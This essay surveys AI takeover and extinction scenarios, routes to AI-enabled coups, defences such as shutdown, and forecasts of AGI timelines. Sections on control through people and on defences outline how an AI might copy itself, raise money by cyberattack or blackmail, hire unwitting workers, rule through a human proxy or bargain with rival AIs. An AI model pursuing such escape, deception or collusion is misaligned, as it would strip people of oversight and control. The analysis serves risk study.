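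The speed matters because it determines how long people have to change their minds. At five times the wartime pace of American fighter production, robot output would double every seven weeks and grow a thousandfold in about 16 months. If output doubled once a year instead, the same growth would take ten years. That period would include at least two American presidential elections and give many workers time to question what they were building.

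In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, expects governments to react once AI masters cyberwarfare and they come under intense pressure to step in. But he thinks this would set back efforts to pause AI, because governments would fear letting China's automated hackers get ahead. Officials could then take firm control of the AI companies and still speed up the technology's development.

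The response to the incidents of 2026 fits both views. OpenAI paused some of its training, which shows that a company in a race can stop when something goes wrong, but the pause lasted only two weeks.

The scenario also needs all four steps to succeed. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 24% chance. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has used the same method, with his own numbers, to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI. This method can underestimate the risk if it leaves out other routes to the same result, and *AI 2027* describes only one route.

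### RAND's study of human extinction

Killing everyone is much harder than governing them. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

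| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and spread out, even for more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered diseases | Possible, but the team could not say how likely | Isolated communities would survive the pandemic |
| Deliberate global warming | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping them |

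Human extinction would be hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study acknowledges that combined methods could be more dangerous than any one of them, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

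Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also need to keep working without human maintainers, because it would still have to find the survivors after most people had died.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that a superintelligent AI need not limit itself to three methods that a human team thought of. This is true, since studying three methods cannot prove that no fourth exists. But the objection would apply to any study, however thorough, and one commenter asked the Observatory for a concrete counterexample. The RAND study's list of requirements is more useful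 than its conclusion.

The Observatory argues more convincingly that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. An AI system that already had control could kill the remaining people at any pace, or leave them alive.

### Control through people, without robots

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in every 8,000. However, the German army had already invaded and could put soldiers in Dutch towns afterwards, which an AI system without robots could not do unless people agreed to be its soldiers. German rule also ended after five years, so it would not count as a takeover in the sense used here. The example shows that an invader can conquer a country with few deaths when it has an army to back its threats.

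Ord suggests that an AI system with internet access could spread backup copies of itself, raise money through cyberattacks or blackmail, and persuade people on a large scale. The Observatory adds that such a system could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it could not. Each stage of this route depends on a different assumption about people.

An AI could build up money only if banks and police failed to trace or freeze it. Hiring people would be easier, since someone paid to install a server doesn't need to know who owns it. But the jobs would have to look ordinary, and the workers would have to not compare notes. If an AI employed 10,000 people and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting something suspicious in a given year, the authorities would receive about ten reports a year. They might ignore all ten, but this would become less likely as the instructions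 became stranger.

Blackmail works only on officials who would rather obey than confess. Some would, but the AI would have to identify them correctly almost every time, because one official who went to the police could expose the method.

The hardest stage would come when people found out that an AI system was giving the orders. A human dictator faces the same problem, since no one can personally force millions of people to obey. Soldiers and officials obey partly because they expect others to obey and to punish those who don't. An AI system could use the same fear, along with money and propaganda, but it would first have to convince people that its side was going to win. It might avoid the problem by ruling through a human leader, who might not know how much of the government's policy came from the AI.

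### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any particular moment giving them a reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems need people to function. Wages account for about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders.

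In this account, the loss of control starts in the economy, as competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes machines more likely to take those jobs. This assumes that customers keep buying from automated companies and that workers cannot organise a strike while their labour still matters.

Governments could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy into politics, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare such a state to countries that live off oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to taxpayers. They assume that people would accept the payments without demanding lasting control in return.

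AI could then make the police and army more powerful and less dependent on people. Better surveillance would let a government stop protests before they grew, and machines would replace the soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. By this stage people would have little power to do anything, so the scenario hardly depends on how they respond.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice some of this but to have trouble coordinating against it. Companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. People might also come to rely on AI for news, advice and company, and find it harder to imagine an alternative. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

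The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this account leaves out too much of what people do. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that it includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Societies in such scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which does not fit the history of technology. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could therefore produce mass movements and political conflict long before AI could run a country.

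Jedlička is right that organised opposition is missing, but opposition only helps if it comes in time. People have the most leverage while companies still need their labour and governments still need their taxes. Norway is encouraging because it was a well-established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens and depends on their work, so it does not show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track figures such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which might show how much leverage people have left.

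### Armed robots in Ukraine and elsewhere

A robot uprising like those in fiction would require machines that can fight without people. The war in Ukraine is the largest test of armed robots so far, and people are still involved in nearly everything the robots do. A pilot typically steers a small attack drone into its target while watching live video. Each side tries to jam the other's radio links, so both have built drones that trail a long optical fibre, which can't be jammed but keeps the drone tied to its pilot.

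Software can also steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight, even if the drone loses the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a large military advantage, but the pilot still chooses the target first.

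Drones that choose their own targets may already have been used in combat. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

Ground robots have begun to do some jobs that once required infantry. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only remote-controlled drones and ground robots. In July 2025, another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots without any Ukrainian infantry present. But human operators made the decisions, and crews had to charge the batteries, load the ammunition and repair the damage.

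To use these machines, an AI system would have to hijack their control links or persuade their operators. Ukraine buys drones from hundreds of manufacturers, and no single system controls them all. Stocks would also run out quickly, because most attack drones are destroyed on impact. A million drones would last 100 days at 10,000 a day, and people make the replacements. Hijacked drones could therefore kill large numbers of people in a surprise attack but could not keep control of a country for long. That would change if robots could also maintain and supply each other.

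### What could stop a takeover

The simplest defence is to switch the AI off. This works well if the AI runs in a few known data centres and the people in charge realise that something is wrong, but neither is certain. A week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI discovered that its own research systems had been compromised. A company can also switch off only the copies it controls. According to 80,000 Hours, security staff at AI companies have told Kokotajlo that Chinese spies could probably steal their models if they really wanted to. If they did, a shutdown in California would leave the stolen copies running.

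Even a perfect off switch works only if someone is willing to use it. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on the AI, turning it off could do immediate harm, while the harm from leaving it on would be uncertain. Axios notes that AI companies also face pressure from investors to keep building.

Rival AI systems could help to detect or resist one that misbehaved, because an attempted takeover would threaten their goals as well as people's. How much protection this gives depends on how many independent systems there are. Kokotajlo imagines one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three models. He counts that as roughly ten minds, since copies of the same model would share the same values. Ten systems might watch each other, but they could also bargain much more easily than millions of separate rivals could. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems eventually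 make a deal.

States have armies, courts and the power to cut off electricity to a data centre, so they would be hard for an AI system with no robots to defeat. In the takeover scenarios, therefore, either the AI gains the state's support before anyone tries to use these powers against it, or the state weakens itself by handing over its work to AI. Several governments would have to make the same mistake, unless the first to make it became powerful enough to defeat the others.

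People could stop a takeover by withholding labour the machines need only if they knew what they were working for and could refuse together. A power station worker who wanted to stop an AI takeover might have to cut off power to a city's hospitals as well. Needing human labour would therefore do less to prevent machines from taking control of people than to prevent them from exterminating people.

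### A coup with AI

Some of these defences fail if the people who control the AI are the ones seizing power. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that AI could end would-be dictators' long-standing need for many other people to cooperate. A general who orders troops to arrest the parliament has to worry that they will refuse. If AI systems and robots did the work of soldiers and officials, a handful of leaders might be able to seize power without their help.

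Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems openly loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would stay hidden while governments and armies adopted the model. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons. The proposed safeguards include training AI to refuse illegal orders, searching models for hidden loyalties, and making sure no one person has exclusive access to the best systems.

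A coup by people using AI needs fewer new inventions than a takeover by AI itself, because people have seized power from one another throughout history and the machines would only have to obey them. Such a coup could also begin before robots can replace an army, since a leader with some loyal troops could use AI for surveillance and administration and rely on people for the rest. The drones used in Ukraine still need operators, but if each operator could control several armed machines, a coup would need fewer willing soldiers.

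A dictatorship enforced by AI systems could last longer than an ordinary one, which often becomes unstable when the dictator dies. The systems could keep enforcing his instructions after his death, and nobody would have to persuade a new generation of officers to be loyal.

Rule by an enhanced elite would leave ordinary people in much the same position as a coup carried out with capable machines, but it would be harder to bring about. It would require far better implants or genetic changes than any that exist, while a coup leader could direct the machines from an ordinary computer. Enhanced people would have the advantage of relying on their own abilities rather than on machines that might not obey them.

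In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a human coup that relies on AI gives misaligned AI an opportunity to take control. The leader has to trust the machines to seize power for him and can't easily have people monitor them at the same time. If the machines then handed him power, that would be good evidence that they were aligned with his wishes, but if they kept it, he would have done the hardest part of the takeover for them.

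## Forecasts that extend measured trends

Many of the earliest dates for very capable AI come from people who extend a measured trend. The trend is usually the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A forecaster needs three numbers: the horizon today (H₀), the time it takes to double (d), and the horizon (T) at which AI could do whatever the forecast is about. If the doubling time stays the same, the horizon after a time t is

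H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and it reaches T when

t = d × log₂(T / H₀)

METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon in March 2026 was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. If the threshold is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it. At an 80% success rate, the horizon starts at about 3 hours and would have to double more than nine times.

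| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 4 months | mid-2028 | spring 2029 |
| 7 months | spring 2030 | second half of 2031 |

If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by only one doubling time, so even a rough measurement can be useful. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it is repeated in each of the seven doublings. The threshold is the least certain number, since no experiment has shown that a 2,000-hour horizon would let AI replace researchers, let alone take over. If the right threshold were 20,000 hours, the date would be about ten months later at the fastest pace in the table and nearly two years later at the slowest.

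### Why published doubling times differ

The first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series but 89 days since 2024. The recent figure may describe current training methods better, but it is based on fewer models and could reflect a temporary burst rather than a lasting trend. It also depends on the tasks used, since METR's older set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period.

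Other estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In May 2026, the UK's AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumed 5.5 months until April, then switched to between 4 and 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update gives about 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. That roughly fits the earlier trend, under which 16 hours in March would have grown to about 50 by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

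The choice of tasks affects the horizon far more than the choice of start date affects its doubling time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with results that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 moves the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about 17 months.

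### Forecasts from computing power

Before METR's chart, the best-known trend forecast used computing power. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. She based her estimates on "biological anchors", which ranged from the computation a human brain performs by adulthood to all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems. She then extended trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford to train such AI.

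Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what the AI would have to do. Her highest and lowest anchors differed by a factor of about 10^17, so the date depended heavily on which anchor she trusted. She has since used time horizons as well. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that she thought it reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026.

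### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model combines trends in computing power and human research staff with the help AI gives researchers. As AI improves, it does more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, which speeds up further improvement. The model's first milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

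The group originally dated this milestone with METR's time horizons, but it could not say what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates give

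5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or about May 2028.

| Input | Kokotajlo's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in August 2026 | 2 | A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2; an Anthropic staff survey found 4 |
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 5 months | Surveys suggest about 2 months, or 3.5 after a correction; he lengthened it partly out of deference to colleagues |
| Uplift with an automated coder | 20 | Judgement; the full model gives 32 |

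The same calculation gives spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, and late 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months. The survey trend is also weak evidence because it compares a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool with an average from a later staff survey.

The group's third method extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Eli Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his uplift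 figures.

The forecasters then adjust the model's results. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Their published forecasts are therefore opinions informed by a model. They apply only if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

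### How the forecasts moved in 2026

When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI as capable as top experts, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because such AI could arrive decades after 2027 but could not arrive before the forecast was published.

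| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time and also made a judgement to lower the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. At a doubling every four months, the lower horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

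The group also compares events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measures the scenario had predicted were progressing at about 65% of its pace. The group's estimate was about 75% by July and 70 to 90% in August. AI's effect on the speed of research was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large that effect was at the start.

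Three months later, they thought that effect was five months ahead of the scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

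The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed roughly 80% of the company's 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The methods Lifland and colleagues use now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the latest comes from extending staff members' reports of how much AI helps them.

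These dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in the all-developer estimate, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3-fold. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

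METR warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

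In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. His lower estimate seems more reasonable than the forecasters', because their model's prediction had just been far off and they could not confidently explain why.

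### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam's criticism applies to any forecast that starts from METR's chart. Forecasters often estimate a new model's horizon from its ECI score, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Naam calculates that these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast date by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing.

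OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026, on research tasks of two to four and four to eight hours, allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a pace that would double it about every year and a half.

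The 80% figures are less certain because they describe tasks much shorter than the ones in the data. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Still, the calculation supports Naam more at high reliability than at 50%. METR found very similar trends at both success rates on its own tasks, so agents may become reliable at a different pace in real work than on the benchmark.

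As Naam notes, *AI 2027* acknowledged that benchmark times might differ considerably from real working times. The forecasters' switch to coding uplift partly answers his objection because uplift concerns real work, but much of the evidence for uplift comes from employees' guesses about their own productivity.

Another objection is that exponential growth eventually slows down. METR replies that its data show no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Tiny differences in the data would therefore lead to very different estimates of where growth stops. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve yet, but it also makes a slowdown hard to predict from the chart.

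### Whether the trend will speed up or slow down

Suppose the doubling time starts at four months. Seven doublings take 28 months if the pace stays constant, 21 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 38 if each takes 10% more. In the accelerating case, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months. Someone who assumes steady acceleration therefore gets an early date for almost any threshold, unless a physical limit ends the acceleration first.

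The main argument for acceleration is that AI will increasingly do the research that improves AI. Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, which AI already does well. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

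Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, though he thinks it may not need to. Other evidence suggests that people still contribute a lot. Small language models fine-tuned by the best AI agents scored 25 to 28% on average across a set of benchmarks, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers. OpenAI's specialists say the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people. One of them thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure this would last.

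Training methods could also run out of easy improvements. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of computing power. If it uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can increase it 50-fold by expanding its total computing power by about half. Once it uses half, it can't grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that progress will therefore probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

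Running the agents is expensive too. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 a day for each researcher. Cheaper models could allow usage to keep growing for a while, but spending cannot keep growing this fast for long.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay progress unless research done by AI made up for it. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months but was not confident in that conclusion. Acceleration during 2027 is therefore plausible, but there is much less evidence that it could continue for several years.

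### From software to physical work

None of these milestones requires a robot, so the dates say little about when AI could do without humans.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to other skills, including mathematics, operating a computer through its screen, and driving. It found exponential improvement in many areas, but from very different starting points. Horizons for computer use were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about once every 20 months. METR warns that the data for any one benchmark are noisy.

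Driving also doesn't suit a time horizon well. The third hour of a drive is usually no harder than the first, so a long drive mainly tests whether the car can avoid rare mistakes. Driving is therefore a useful comparison for robots that must work for months without help, but a poor one for a robot learning a complicated repair.

There is no comparable long-running trend for robots that handle objects. Astra did much better than Fable 5 at putting a block in a bowl, but that compares only two models on one easy task. Any forecast of when robots will do general manual work therefore has to assume both a starting point and a pace of improvement.

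Suppose robots now succeed half the time at unfamiliar manual tasks that take a person one minute, and that they would need to handle eight-hour repairs to maintain a power station. Both numbers are guesses. The horizon would have to double about nine times, which would take three years at the four-month pace for software and 15 years at the pace of Tesla's driving system. Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI by about 2036 would require a doubling roughly every year, without allowing time to build enough robots. Lee's median of 50 years would imply a doubling every five or six years, but his forecast depends more on the robots' cost and durability, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

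If physical skills improve more slowly than software, AI might do most research and office work a decade before robots can maintain the machines it runs on. An AI system that gained control during that decade would still depend on human labour. The gap might shrink if AI also speeds up robotics research, but testing whether a robot's joints wear out would still take months.

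## Forecasts that rest on expert judgement

Estimating the date of a takeover from a chart of time horizons requires someone to judge which horizon would matter and what would happen afterwards, so many forecasters ask people directly for a year or a probability. The answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. In the longest-running series of surveys, two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 56 years apart.

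### How many opinions become one number

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues to fill in a questionnaire at intervals of a year or more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly questions the same people. They include experts such as computer scientists and economists, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions), and members of the public. On the website Metaculus, anyone can make and update forecasts, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

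Combining the answers takes some judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each AI Impacts respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. If they average the curves, and one person gives a 90% chance by 2042 while another gives 10%, the group's forecast is a 50% chance by 2042, although neither person thinks the chances are even.

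Forecasts of events that have since happened, or failed to happen, can be scored. The Brier score for one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. If one person gave a 90% chance that a company would ship a million robots next year and another gave 60%, they would score 0.01 and 0.16 if it did, but 0.81 and 0.36 if it didn't. The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

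Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, are almost no help in judging forecasts of human extinction. If people survived, forecasters who gave extinction a 0.4% and a 3% chance would get nearly the same scores, 0.00002 and 0.0009. If people went extinct, nobody could score the forecasts. The best available substitute is a forecaster's record on short-term questions, but nobody knows how well skill on those questions carries over to events decades away.

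### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw an even chance of each.

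| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 date for full automation comes from the median answer of 100 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fullest account of them.

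An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why, though they think the different definitions and questions contribute to the gap.

One likely reason is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest the tests AI keeps passing, while "every occupation" suggests surgeons and plumbers. Respondents asked about occupations also first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated, including one they expected to be among the last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility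 that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. Since the researchers have not settled on one date, a headline that "experts expect human-level AI by 2042" reports the answer to only one of the two questions.

AI Impacts received only 2,052 replies from the 19,874 addresses it wrote to, a response rate of about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruited from. AI Impacts also published the answers more than 18 months after collecting them, so they predate the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra.

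### Why 2050 is a conditional forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do, and forecasters have to define it before they can estimate when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

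FRI asked its panel for the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert gave 80%. FRI then asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Putting the two answers together gives

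0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

as the rough chance of AGI by 2050. Experts also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 on the same condition, which becomes 60%. The year with an even chance overall is therefore about 2057. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

This date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though FRI's definition leaves out physical work. FRI's definition is harder to meet in other ways, because the system has to be on sale and a majority of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. AI Impacts also asked different people and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Nobody has put both questions to the same group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

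The panel expected software to improve much more slowly than the trend in time horizons implies. The median expert expected an AI system to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. All three groups thought the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be between 3 and 4 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours within six months. The experts' forecast of 2030 can be right only if progress slows almost immediately, which they may have good reasons to expect.

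### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, with very different tests. The question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass several language tests and an exam, and to learn to play an old video game. The harder question adds difficult programming problems and a long conversation in which judges try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robot hardware and ordinary written instructions. Forecasters on the site have usually put the harder milestone several years after the weaker one.

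The model-car task makes the harder question more relevant to robots than FRI's definition of AGI is. A model car has many small parts that must fit together, and GPT-6 Astra failed every time it tried to unscrew a nut or a bottle cap with a real robot arm. An AI system might therefore pass all the other tests years before a robot could assemble the car. Assembling a model on a table would still be far easier than finding a fault in a power station.

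Denain and Rivière launched a series of Metaculus questions on the future of robotics alongside their report on robot production. Such forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of AGI if they concern something countable, such as the number of humanoids built in a year. They are also directly relevant to the chances of a robot uprising.

### Probabilities of extinction or disempowerment

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do not estimate harm, so AI Impacts asks about harm separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, which asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The means are higher than the medians because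 a minority gave very large numbers.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that researchers disagree widely. In 2024, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders can't defer to experts who have no common view. He is right about the exact number, but 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, across three versions of the question, so more than a handful of them are concerned.

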